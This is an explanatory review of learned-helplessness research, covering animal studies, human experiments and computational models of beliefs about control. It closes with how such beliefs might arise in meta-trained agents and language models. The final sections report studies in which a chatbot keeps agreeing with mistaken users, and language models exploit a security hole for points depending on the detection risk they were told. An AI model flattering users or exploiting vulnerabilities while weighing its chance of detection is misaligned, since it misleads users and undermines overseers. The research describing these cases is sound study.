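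They changed their minds mainly because of experiments on rats' brains. A rat turns a small wheel with its front paws to end a shock to its tail, while a yoked rat gets the same shocks but its wheel does nothing. Amat, Baratta and colleagues (2005), in *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior*, used a drug to silence the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, during the shocks. As Baratta and colleagues describe the results, the rats with working wheels still learned to turn them at the normal rate. But when they later had to escape from shocks in a shuttle box, they did as badly as rats that had never had control. Silencing the region made no difference to the yoked rats.

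In a later experiment, researchers instead used a drug to activate the same region in rats that couldn't end their shocks, and these rats escaped well afterward.

The result for the yoked rats is a serious problem for the original theory. If they had been using this region to learn that the wheel was useless, silencing it should have prevented their helplessness. Perhaps they learned it somewhere else in the brain. But Baratta and colleagues explain the result without any such learning. Shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases the chemical messenger serotonin, and this serotonin inhibits escape and increases fear. When the cortex detects control, it inhibits these cells. Researchers can prevent helplessness by inhibiting the cells during inescapable shock, and can produce it without shock by activating them.

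The timing also fits, because the effects of inescapable shock in animals usually last only two or three days, about as long as the serotonin cells stay oversensitive. It would be odd for an animal to so quickly forget a belief it had formed under such extreme conditions. Five of the 1967 dogs still failed after a week, but by then they had also endured shocks in the shuttle box itself.

The benefits of control last much longer. Rats that could end shocks when they were 35 days old were still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later. Control over shocks also protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, even though the defeat happened on a different floor of the building with different experimenters. A simple counting rule can't explain this difference, because it gives each kind of experience the same weight no matter how long ago it happened.

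Schulz's yoked experiment on copies of a language model also gives stronger evidence that having control helps than that lacking it harms.

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) raises two objections to the new account. First, nobody has shown that the cortex receives the same input during escapable and inescapable shock, so the difference in its activity is hard to interpret. Second, laboratory rats have probably never had much control over anything. If helplessness is the loss of an expectation of control, an experiment has to create that expectation before taking it away. The paper proposes giving animals a long period of control followed by a long period without it.

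That experiment is reasonable, but the existing results don't favour the objection. The dogs that first learned to escape and then received inescapable shocks went through roughly this sequence, and they were protected from helplessness.

Experiments on people provide a better objection. Students became helpless after three or four card puzzles, which are hardly prolonged pain. In Hiroto and Seligman's study, students who only listened to the tones heard the same ones as the yoked students and did not become helpless, so the noise itself can't have caused the helplessness. Baratta and colleagues themselves warn that different procedures may produce different phenomena through different brain processes. "Learned helplessness" probably covers at least two things, an unlearned reaction in shocked rats and something closer to a conclusion in frustrated students.

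### Perhaps rewards were just too rare

Even in people, the discouragement may come from low or rare rewards rather than from a belief about control. In *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, Teodorescu and Erev tried to separate these two explanations with a simple game.

They gave 120 students a screen with 120 keys and 100 turns. Pressing a new key used up 1 point and had a fixed chance of winning 11. Pressing a key they had already tried left their score unchanged. The chance of winning was 10%, 20% or 100%, depending on the group, so trying new keys was always the best strategy on average. Half of the students played by these rules throughout. Each of the others was paired with one of them and, for the first 50 turns, won only when that partner won, whichever key they pressed. They got control back for the last 50 turns.

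| Chance that a new key wins | Students with control throughout | Students who lacked control at first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Exploration fell from about 70% of turns to 40% | About the same fall |
| 20% | Stayed at about 70% | Fell to about 40% and stayed low after control returned |
| 100% | Explored a lot | Explored less at first, then recovered at once |

Helplessness in the usual sense appeared only in the middle row. In the top row, students who had always had control also gave up, so they probably didn't do so because they believed they lacked control.

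The researchers also measured how much control the students thought they had. After the game, the students predicted the results of another player's choices, and the researchers checked how much the predicted chance of winning depended on the key. At 20%, the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly, although one group explored much less. At 100%, the students who had lacked control perceived less control but explored just as much once they had it. Direct ratings of control didn't explain the behaviour either.

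Teodorescu and Erev propose that people decide by recalling a few past attempts. Suppose someone recalls three at random and explores only if those three made a profit overall. If new keys win 10% of the time, 73% of such samples contain no win, compared with 51% if they win 20% of the time and none if they always win. The researchers' full model adds some random exploration early on and reproduces the main results without assuming anything about control.

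The experiment is less decisive than it looks. When new keys win 10% of the time, trying one gains only 0.1 points on average, and after trying twenty, about 39% of players will have won at most once and so lost points overall. Even someone with a perfect memory could reasonably stop. At 20%, only about 7% of players would be that unlucky. Yoking also changed how often exploring won points. If a partner explored on 70% of turns and won on 20% of those, the yoked student's new keys won only about 14% of the time. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in perceived control.

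### Control in a system that keeps moving

Hew and Bramley reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rewards in their real-time experiment, *Causal inference and learned helplessness*. The 93 participants saw three linked sliders that moved by themselves. They could move two of the sliders, but lost 1 point for each step they did so, and they earned 5 points for each step that the third spent inside a target region. For half of the participants, the first three rounds had weak, erratic links between sliders and much more random noise. Everyone had good control in the last three rounds. The target region was also twice as wide for some participants.

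People who had started with little control intervened about 4.6 fewer times per round, out of a possible 30, once they regained it. The width of the target made no significant difference, but Hew and Bramley acknowledge that widening it is a crude way to make rewards more common. Weak links also made each action less likely to earn a reward, so the experiment didn't fully separate low control from rare rewards for acting.

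In both experiments, though, people's sense of control was a poor predictor of how much they would act. Hew and Bramley's participants reported more control when they had more of it and when the target was wider. But adding these ratings to the statistical model, along with several other measures, didn't improve its predictions of how often they intervened. People whose actions had more often made no difference in the early rounds later acted more but reported less control.

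A long dispute about depression raises a similar doubt. According to *Illusions of causality*, a classic experiment found that depressed people were better than others at noticing when they had no control. If so, healthy people would be the ones with a false belief about their control. But Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, found that this "depressive realism" doesn't replicate well.

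Where the effect does appear, passivity may be the cause. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* points out that depressed people press the button less often in these experiments, so the light less often happens to come on when they press it. On this explanation, acting less changes what people believe about control, whereas the helplessness models assume the reverse.

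### Can the models survive this?

The Bayesian models can mostly accommodate the default-passivity account, because a prior can be innate. An animal born with the assumption that only one situation in ten is controllable would behave exactly like one that started at one half and then met eight uncontrollable situations. Eight controllable situations would bring either animal's estimate up to one half. Animals would still learn about control as the models describe, but from a lower starting estimate.

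The innate prior can't apply everywhere, because dogs that had received no shocks in the harness mostly jumped. A modeller would have to say that animals assume they can't control prolonged pain in particular. The modeller would also have to explain why the harm fades in days while the protection lasts for weeks, perhaps by letting the two kinds of evidence fade at different speeds. Both additions are plausible, but a model becomes harder to refute if modellers can freely add assumptions like these.

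The silenced rats fit a hierarchical model surprisingly well. They learned that this wheel ended this shock and used that knowledge, but it didn't help them anywhere else. In the model of Rigoli and colleagues, this could be described as a rise in specific controllability with no change in generalised controllability. Female rats show something similar without any drug. Baratta and colleagues found that they learn to turn the wheel as well as males do but get no protection from it, apparently because they learn it as a habit. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, control protected the females too. So an animal can use control without drawing any general conclusion from it.

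Rare rewards are a bigger problem for the models, because a researcher who fitted a control prior to a learner discouraged by them might still get a low estimate and recommend the wrong treatment. Researchers could check for this by leaving the rewards as they are and proving to people that their choices now matter. People held back by a belief that they lacked control should start exploring again, but the proof should make little difference to those discouraged because wins were rare.

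## How well can a person's belief about control be read from behaviour?

Most experiments on helplessness compare groups, so they can show that people who lacked control explore less on average, but not what any one person believes. A diagnosis needs an estimate of each person's belief about control, separate from how much they want the reward. The estimate should also stay roughly the same when the person retakes the test, and help predict what they do elsewhere. Researchers have tried at least four ways of getting such an estimate from people's choices, and each meets only some of these requirements.

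### Separating control from wanting

Huys and colleagues wanted two numbers for each person who played their slot machines: γ, the control the person assumes, and β, their sensitivity to reward. β comes in where the model turns the value Q of each machine into a probability of choosing it:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

With β at zero, the person chooses at random. The higher β is, the more reliably they pick the machine with the highest value. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect as doubling β, so choices alone can't show whether someone cares more about points or chooses more consistently.

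Choices in the casino didn't separate β from γ very well either. When the researchers tried out their fitting procedure in simulations, the two estimates were correlated, so an error in one could produce an error in the other. They therefore gave everyone a second task, with 300 choices between two stacks of cards whose chances of winning drifted over time. A much simpler rule works here. After each card, the value of that stack moves a fixed fraction ε of the way towards the result r:

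Q ← (1 − ε)Q + εr

This rule doesn't include beliefs about control, so the card choices give an estimate of β that doesn't depend on γ. The researchers assumed that each person has the same β in both tasks, which removed the correlation.

Fifteen people with major depression and 17 healthy people took part. The model with assumed control gave their casino choices an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for the simpler rule and 0.37 for guessing. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire behaved as if they assumed less control, and people who reported less pleasure were less sensitive to reward. The link between hopelessness and assumed control was much stronger in the second half of the casino, where the machines had become reliable. Helplessness may have carried over from the erratic first half, or hopeless people may have arrived with a low expectation of control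 and kept it. Everyone visited the rooms in the same order, so the results don't separate these explanations.

The researchers then tried to tell patients from healthy people using only γ and β. A straight line on a graph of the two classified 83% of people correctly, including 69% of patients (its sensitivity) and 94% of healthy people (its specificity). A sensitivity of 69% is impossible with 15 patients, since ten would be 67% and eleven 73%. All three figures fit 9 of 13 patients and 16 of 17 healthy people, so two patients are probably missing from this analysis.

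Huys and colleagues report no test of the line on anyone except the people they used to place it. A line fitted to 30 people will usually classify new people less accurately. Even without this problem, the sample is so small that the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

Suppose the figures are exactly right, though, and a health service gives the test to 10,000 people, 5% of whom are depressed:

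| | Test says depressed | Test says healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 depressed people | 345 | 155 |
| 9,500 other people | 570 | 8,930 |

Only 345 of the 915 positive results, or 38%, are correct. In a clinic where half of the people were depressed, 92% of positive results would be correct. The 38% would fall to about 24% if the line had misclassified one more of the 17 healthy people.

This is a test for depression, not for a belief about control. It used both numbers, and Huys and colleagues don't report how well reward sensitivity would have done by itself. They also point out that they compared depressed people only with healthy ones, so they can't say whether the pattern is specific to depression. The link with hopelessness is more relevant to measuring beliefs about control, but it comes from a sample of 32 people.

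### Fight the robber or hand over the tips?

*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (Granwald, Dayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study that estimates the belief more directly, as how likely a person thinks an action is to succeed before they have tried it. In the study, 279 people did two tasks with different stories. In one, they imagined meeting a robber while walking home from a bar job with the night's tips, and could hand over the money or fight for it. In the other, they ran a factory where a machine was breaking down, and could let it break or try to repair it. Fighting and repairing used up points whether or not they worked.

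Both tasks involve the same calculation. Let o be the points at stake, c the points that acting uses up, and p the chance that acting works. Acting is worth p × o − c more than doing nothing, so a person should act whenever p is greater than c/o. Someone who gives up 40 points to fight for 100 presumably thinks they have at least a 40% chance. The researchers could narrow down what each person believed by varying the stakes over many trials.

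Each block had twelve robbers or twelve machines, and each of these had its own chance of success, from about 8% to 92%. People met the same one four to eight times in a row and then started afresh with another. The model describes their starting belief as if they had already seen s successes and f failures:

s = μ(1/v − 1)

f = (1 − μ)(1/v − 1)

Here μ is the chance of success they expect, and v is how unsure they are about it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their belief at any time is s/(s + f). A success adds 1 to s, a failure adds 1 to f, and handing over the money changes neither.

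For example, a person with μ = 0.6 and v = 0.2 starts with s = 2.4 and f = 1.6. One lost fight lowers their belief to 0.48. If fighting this robber for 100 points uses up 50, they should now hand over the money, and they will learn nothing more about this robber unless the stakes change. After the same loss, someone with the same μ but a v of 0.05 would still put the chance of winning at 0.57 and fight again. So two equally optimistic people can differ a lot in how easily they give up.

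A model with one prior for both tasks explained the choices better than a model with a separate prior for each. When the researchers fitted the tasks separately, people's values of μ in the second block correlated at 0.56 between the tasks, so people's order from least to most optimistic was fairly similar in both. The actual values matched poorly. The share of variance that one task explained in the other was negative, which presumably means that a person's μ in one task predicted their μ in the other less accurately than the group average would have.

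The estimates were fairly stable over time. When 101 people came back about 16 days later, the agreement for μ was 0.75, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.73 for a standard mood questionnaire in the same study. But the estimates were only weakly related to mood. More optimistic people reported slightly more positive feelings in the first block (a correlation of 0.12) and at the follow-up (0.23), but not in the second block (0.03). The first-block correlation was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed three inattentive participants. The participants were also members of the public, and the link might be stronger in patients.

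A more basic problem is that acting is always a gamble in these tasks, whereas doing nothing has a certain outcome. In both tasks, a person who dislikes gambles will therefore look like one who expects to fail, and the model has no separate parameter for attitude to risk. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* (Nassar and Gold, 2013) uses simulated data to show that a model with this kind of omission can pass the standard checks of fit and still give biased estimates of everything it includes. The tasks also can't separate a belief that one lacks control from a belief that success is rare, because the two are equivalent here.

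### Predicting with and without one's own actions

*Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* (Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that avoids both difficulties by using no rewards. People explored a small world of three shapes. On each turn they saw the current shape in two colours and picked one, and then another shape appeared. The next shape depended on the colour they picked under some rules, and only on the current shape under others. The rules were a little noisy and changed without warning.

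Every six or seven turns, the researchers asked the person what would come next if they picked one colour, and what would come next if they picked the other. Someone who gives the same answer to both questions is treating the world as uncontrollable, whatever they say about it.

The researchers define control by transfer entropy, which is how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the next state:

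transfer entropy = H(next state | current state) − H(next state | current state, action)

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains once one knows what stands after the bar. The table works it out for rules without noise.

| The world and the person | Uncertainty, knowing the shape | Uncertainty, knowing the shape and the colour | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current shape determines the next one | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
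| Each colour leads to a different shape, and the person picks both equally often | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each colour leads to a different shape, but the person always picks the same colour | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The next shape is random | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

Outcome entropy, the measure Huys and colleagues used, would give the world in the first row a high controllability score, but transfer entropy correctly gives it zero. The third row shows a limitation of transfer entropy, which is that it depends on the person's actions as well as on the world. Someone who never varies their actions will find no sign of control even where they have it.

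Ligneul and colleagues propose that people keep two models of the world. A "spectator" model predicts the next state from the current state alone, and an "actor" model also uses the action. The driver of a car has to take their own hand movements into account to predict where it will go, while a passenger can ignore theirs. After each turn, the person compares the probabilities that the two models had given to what actually happened, and updates a running estimate of control, Ω:

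Ω ← Ω + η(p_actor − p_spectator − Ω)

The learning rate η sets how much the latest turn counts. The weight ω that the person puts on the actor model then depends on whether Ω is above a personal threshold:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(Ω − threshold)))

Suppose Ω has reached 0.3 and k, which sets how sharply the weight changes around the threshold, is 10. A person with a threshold of 0.1 puts 88% of the weight on the actor model, while a person with a threshold of 0.4 puts only 27% on it. Both have seen the same evidence, but the second person needs more of it before believing that they have influence. A high threshold is probably the closest thing in any of these methods to a helpless prior.

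In 50 people, the full model correctly predicted 72.1% of the time whether a person would treat the world as controllable, compared with 66.5% for the actor model alone. The researchers then tested whether lack of control in one task changes the threshold in another. Twenty-seven people learned which of six keys prevented a mild electric shock, while 27 yoked partners received the same shocks whatever they pressed. All 54 then did the shapes task, which involved no shocks.

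The yoked group's threshold was 1.1 standard deviations higher than the other group's, and they relied more on the spectator model. They were about as accurate as the other group, so they don't seem to have just stopped trying. In the yoked group, but not the other, people who had been more anxious beforehand relied more on the spectator model.

This is good evidence that a belief about control can carry over, but it depends heavily on the model. In the raw answers, the yoked group gave the same prediction for both colours only somewhat more often, a difference that was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.045) but wouldn't have been on a two-sided one. The experiment also had no group without shocks, so it can't show whether lacking control raised the threshold or having control lowered it. The second explanation is plausible, given the rat experiments. The researchers measured each person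 only once, straight after the shocks, so a high threshold could be temporary.

### Falling back on reflexes

People may also fall back on inborn, Pavlovian reactions when they seem to have little control. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) bases a model of this on the statistical argument for passivity, that if a learner's actions make no difference and it has little data, it does better to ignore them. The model's Pavlovian predictor learns only how often reward follows each cue, while its instrumental predictor learns this for each combination of cue and action.

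The model weighs the two by Bayesian comparison. L is the log of the odds that the person lacks control, and it changes after each outcome r, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

L ← L + r log(θ_P/θ_I) + (1 − r) log((1 − θ_P)/(1 − θ_I))

θ_P and θ_I are the chances of reward that the Pavlovian and instrumental predictors had given. The Pavlovian weight is w = 1/(1 + exp(−L)), and the instrumental predictor gets the rest. Suppose the two start out equal, a reward arrives, and the Pavlovian predictor had put its chance at 50% and the instrumental one at 75%. L falls by 0.41 and the Pavlovian weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

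Dorfman and Gershman tested this with coloured shapes. For one shape, pressing a key won money 75% of the time, and for another, not pressing did. People have a reflex to act when they see a promising cue, so they find the second shape harder. The difference in accuracy between the two shapes measures the reflex. A third shape set the level of control. In the high-control condition, pressing the key for this shape won 80% of the time. In the low-control condition, pressing and not pressing each won half of the time, so there was no right answer.

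As predicted, the reflex was stronger with low control, but not by much. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations in the first experiment (185 people) and 0.18 in the second (129 people). At 0.31, a randomly chosen person from the low-control group would have a stronger reflex than one from the other group only about 59% of the time. The researchers also excluded 140 of their 454 recruits for making too many mistakes. People with a very strong urge to press are bound to press when they shouldn't, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most interesting cases.

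Another drawback of this method is that it doesn't estimate what a person believed about control before the task. The researchers gave everyone the same starting value of L because that fit the data better than using a separate value for each person, so the model only tracks how control shifts behaviour during the task. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* also criticises the method's measure of control for fluctuating a lot even when actual control stays constant.

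Later work with similar tasks gives mixed support. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making*, low control made no difference to a simple score for reflexive responding, although a fitted parameter for it moved in the expected direction. According to *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, earlier studies found stronger reflexes in people exposed to trauma but weaker ones in people with depression. If depressed people assume they have little control, the theory predicts that their reflexes would be stronger. The scores can also be unreliable. *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks* found an agreement of only 0.17 between sessions for how well people withheld a response to win, which makes up half of the reflex measure.

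### Does the number mean the same thing in another task?

All of these methods take a number from one kind of task and give it a name such as "assumed control". Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested whether such names can be trusted. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks and fitted a model to each. The average learning rate after good outcomes was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. All the parameters varied more between tasks than between people.

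The learning rate after bad outcomes was less consistent across tasks. In one task it fell during childhood and was lowest at about 13 to 15, while in another it rose into adulthood. A psychologist who used only one of these tasks would have reached a confident and quite possibly wrong conclusion about how children learn. But the tasks rewarded different behaviour. In one, a bad outcome always meant a wrong choice, so it was worth learning from quickly. In the other, a quarter of the right choices also went unrewarded. People seem to have adjusted their learning to each task, and the fitted learning rate reflected this. Poor fitting doesn't explain the result, because when Eckstein and colleagues simulated players with the same parameters in every task, their analysis correctly found that these players were consistent.

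Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, found much the same in 548 people and five tasks. The parameters were stable over two weeks, but those that were supposed to measure similar things in different tasks were mostly unrelated, except for parameters like β, which describe how consistently people choose the better option. Parameters were related to symptoms in only two of the five tasks, and only weakly. A parameter may therefore be stable only because it captures how a person handles one particular task.

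Granwald and colleagues' method meets this objection best of the four, because they estimated the same belief in two tasks and found that it partly carried over from one to the other. But the two tasks have the same arithmetic and differ mainly in their stories. Eckstein and colleagues found that parameters carried over better between similar tasks, so this was a fairly easy test to pass.

Ligneul and colleagues changed people's control in one task and saw the effect in another that had no shocks, no rewards and a different goal. The effect evidently carried over, but this doesn't show that a person with a high threshold for shapes would have a high threshold for anything else. Granwald and colleagues expect this threshold to be related to the prior in their own tasks. Measuring the threshold and the prior in the same people would be a much harder test than giving them a second task about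 robbers.

The slot-machine method is more exposed to differences between tasks because it takes β from the cards and assumes that the same value applies in the casino. β belongs to the one family of parameters that tends to carry over between tasks, but Eckstein and colleagues found that even for this family, people's values differed from task to task. Any mismatch in β could show up as a false difference in γ. Dorfman and Gershman avoid this problem only because they don't estimate each person's starting belief.

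Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) show what a better check could look like in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*. They fitted three tasks at once, using a single hidden value for each reward, punishment or effort, then left out some of each person's choices and predicted them. The hidden values generally predicted these choices better than the person's own ratings of the same items. Most of the estimates also correlated above 0.5 with estimates from four weeks later. Nobody seems to have done this for beliefs about control, but the four methods could easily be tested in the same way.

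Fitted measures should also be compared with people's own ratings, because asking people how much control they have takes little effort and works surprisingly well. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) exposed 130 people to shocks and noise, which 50 of them could stop. People's ratings of control only partly matched the facts: 31 of the 80 people with no control gave steady, middling ratings, and 8 of the 50 with control gave low ones. People with low ratings felt more helpless and their mood worsened more, even after the researchers adjusted for how much control each person really had. They had also sat through slightly more shocks and noise, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a fitted measure is worth the extra work only if it predicts something that a seven-point rating would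 miss, and none of the four studies tested that.

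## What in a trained agent could play the part of a belief about control?

Researchers could fit a number like γ or Ω to an artificial agent's choices, as they do with people's. The number would measure a belief about control only if something in the agent responded to evidence about whether its actions matter and affected whether the agent tries. A standard policy network has no obvious component that does this, since none of its weights represents how much its actions matter.

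Schulz and Scheuber offer a simple way to narrow down where such a belief could be stored. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the text in its context and chance. A fresh start clears the context, so any state that remains must be in the weights. The same reasoning applies to other agents with a memory. Some agents also have an explicit world model, which predicts what each action would lead to. A belief about control could be in the memory, the weights or the world model, and it would behave differently in each.

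### A memory trained on many tasks

The best candidate comes from agents trained on many tasks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the procedure, a form of meta-learning. Each training episode starts with an empty memory and a task drawn at random from a fixed mix. The memory is a set of numbers that the network passes from one step to the next. Training adjusts the weights so that the agent does well on average across the mix. The designers then freeze the weights, but the agent can still adapt to a new task because its experience changes its memory, which in turn changes what it does.

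Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why the result should resemble Bayesian inference. Suppose the mix has 900 rooms in which trying never earns a reward and 100 in which a try succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent tries once in each room, 910 tries fail, and only 10 of those failures happen in controllable rooms. So among episodes that begin with a failure, 1.1% are controllable, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave the agent in the Beta example when it started at 10%. A network that predicts well after a failure has to behave as if it had done this calculation, although nobody programmed the rule into it. In general, the ideal prediction is

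P(next | past) = Σ P(next | task, past) × P(task | past)

with the sum taken over all tasks in the mix. The share of each task in training acts as the prior. For an agent that also chooses actions, the ideal policy explores exactly as much as pays off on average in that mix. The argument assumes that training finds the ideal strategy and that the agent's real task is one of those in the mix.

Ortega and colleagues also warn that meta-learning can arise unplanned when an agent with limited memory learns from one long stream of experience. In that case, the designers can't easily control what the agent learns.

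Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten small prediction problems and four games with two slot machines, for all of which they could calculate the Bayesian answer. The trained networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones. They then learned a mapping from the networks' memory states to the ideal learner's states, and another in the opposite direction. The first worked well, but the second was less accurate, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, an ideal learner predicting coin tosses only counts heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, but a network may store them differently.

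Decoding an agent's memory is therefore a risky way to look for a belief. In the slot-machine games, even untrained networks had memory states that could be translated fairly accurately into ideal ones. A large random network gives almost every history its own state, so a good decoder can recover the right belief even though the network does not use it. A researcher who decoded "low control" from an agent's memory would still have to change that part of the memory and check whether the agent's behaviour changed.

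In several small experiments, Alver and Precup (*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, 2021) found support for treating an agent's memory activity as its belief about the task. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, 2025) are more cautious. They found that ordinary meta-trained agents can act almost optimally without forming a compact belief, but struggle when they have to look for information. In one of their tasks, nine slot machines pay 1 point and a tenth pays 5. An eleventh pays at most 1, but the exact amount reveals which machine pays 5, so a player should start there. Agents coped with such tasks only if they had an extra module that learned to predict future observations and rewards. Helplessness is largely a failure to look for information, so an agent may fail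 to try because training never gave it a usable belief, rather than because its belief is pessimistic.

### A prior that experience can't correct

In the example with 1,000 rooms, the agent's memory holds evidence about the current room, but the 10% is in the frozen weights. Suppose that each room allows two tries, each with the earlier penalty of 0.2, and that the designers now use the agent where 90% of rooms are controllable. With only two tries per room, trying isn't worthwhile if just 10% of rooms are controllable, so the agent never tries and forgoes about 1.2 points per room. It will never recover, because each new room starts with an empty memory. It also gets no warning that the new place is different. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain to be.

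To produce the kind of belief the helplessness models describe, designers would have to let the memory last over many rooms and vary the share of controllable rooms from one training run to the next. If every share were equally common, the ideal memory would keep the same counts as in the Beta example. This agent could become helpless through experience and also recover.

Language models similarly adapt to the text in their context, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, behaved much like an ideal Bayesian learner on a mix of task types. After three or four examples, the transformer did almost as well as a learner that was told the task type in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as inference that the network learns once and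 then reuses, together with any assumptions it picked up from the training mix.

Those assumptions can be wrong. The transformers in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) learned from prompts that could include a description of the task. In one training mix, 10% of the descriptions were irrelevant. The networks gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was relevant. Nothing in a description shows how reliable such descriptions are, so the networks had no basis for raising the weight, and they gained only 60% as much from the descriptions as an ideal learner would have. The helplessness models describe the same error, with "my actions matter" in place of "descriptions are reliable".

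Networks don't always stay within their prior, though. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to work out linear rules from examples. Each rule has a direction in ten-dimensional space, and in training all the rules lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. Exact Bayesian inference with this prior would give zero probability to any rule outside that range, whatever the examples. Networks trained on angles of up to about 120 degrees failed on rules far outside their range, but those trained on wider ranges handled every direction, including those they had never met.

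So an agent trained without any controllable tasks might still be able to discover control, even though the Bayesian model predicts that it would not. How far this extends to large language models is unclear. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) cites several studies that found only limited extrapolation to new kinds of task, and *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models may only select among mechanisms they already have.

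### What the weights can hold

An agent with no memory from one situation to the next has to store what it learns in its weights, where the closest thing to a belief about control is a comparison of action values. If the value function gives every action in a situation the same value, the agent is treating its choice as irrelevant. A researcher could use these values to compute Boureau and colleagues' measure, which is the value of the best action minus the average value. But this gives a separate number for each situation, not a general belief, and rare rewards would shrink the differences just as a lack of control would. Many algorithms also estimate only the value of each situation, so they provide no action values to compare.

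The weights determine how similar two situations are, which the Bayesian models leave to the modeller. When an update makes the agent less likely to act in one situation, it changes weights that the network also uses in others, so the agent becomes less likely to act wherever the network processes the scene similarly. The agent overgeneralizes without drawing any conclusion about control, and the effect persists when a new episode begins.

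### World models that confirm themselves

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. An agent with an explicit world model can keep a probability for each degree of slipperiness, update these probabilities as it drives, and use them to plan. The ideal driver brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery the track is, even though this slows the first run.

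A belief about control would be easiest to find in an agent like this. A researcher could compare the model's predictions for different actions, much as Ligneul and colleagues asked people what would follow each colour. But the agent learns the model from its own behaviour, so it has no evidence for its predictions about actions it never takes.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse this problem with a theory by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. The agent has a set of possible world models, each with its own value of a parameter θ, and the truth may not be among them. With enough experience, the agent settles on the best-fitting model, which is the one that minimizes

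Σ π(a) × D(a, θ)

Here π(a) is how often the agent takes action a. D(a, θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions for that action are from what really happens. An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so errors about it don't count. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under a model that fits best when the agent always takes that action. Xu and colleagues call such a state self-confirming.

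One of their examples is a chatbot that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Suppose users reward agreement 60% of the time and correction 80% of the time, but in all of the chatbot's world models the two chances add up to 100%. If the chatbot always agrees, the best-fitting model gives agreement a 60% chance of reward and correction only 40%, so the chatbot keeps agreeing. The best-fitting model would give correction the higher chance only if the chatbot already corrected users more than a quarter of the time.

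The same reasoning applies to an agent that never tries. If a try uses up 0.2 and a success earns 1, trying pays whenever the chance of success is above 20%. Let the real chance be 90%. What happens depends on which chances the agent's world model can represent:

| Chances the model can represent | If the agent never tries | If someone makes it try |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | It expects 10% at most and still doesn't try | It settles on 10%, the nearest value, and stops again |
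| 0% to 100% | No belief meets any contrary evidence, so a pessimistic one can last | It learns that the chance is 90% and keeps trying |
| 30% to 100% | It expects at least 30%, so it soon starts trying | It learns that the chance is 90% and keeps trying |

Two agents can both fail to act because of different faults. If an agent can represent any probability that acting will succeed, it lacks only evidence, and making it try is a cure. An agent whose model cannot represent a probability above 10% will relapse even after it gets that evidence. Xu and colleagues prove their theorem for deception, where acting is the worse choice, and use a remark to cover the case where acting is better.

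A belief is strictly self-confirming only if the agent has exactly zero chance of trying. Many trained agents give every action at least a small probability, so they will eventually try and collect the evidence against the belief. But the theory describes where learning ends up, not how long it takes, and in practice a one-in-ten-thousand chance of trying may have much the same effect as zero.

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on language models from six families. In one game, a model could report a security hole for 10 points or exploit it. Exploiting earned 100 points if security didn't notice and lost 100 if it did, so it scored more on average than reporting when the risk of detection was below 45%. The researchers varied the real risk from 0 to 100%. Each game lasted 50 turns, with the last ten results in the model's context. Models whose prompt put the risk above 90% almost never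 exploited the hole, even when there was no risk and exploiting would have earned 90 more points a turn. Models whose prompt put it below 10% exploited the hole nearly every time, even as detection became certain. Models instructed to go by the observed frequency but keep their estimate between 10% and 60% behaved in between.

The cautious models look helpless, but they show little about how such a belief could form. Their prompt also made safety the highest priority, and the overconfident models' prompt told them to rarely update their estimate, even after failures. Both groups may simply have followed instructions. The weights never changed, so removing the prompt would have removed the "belief".

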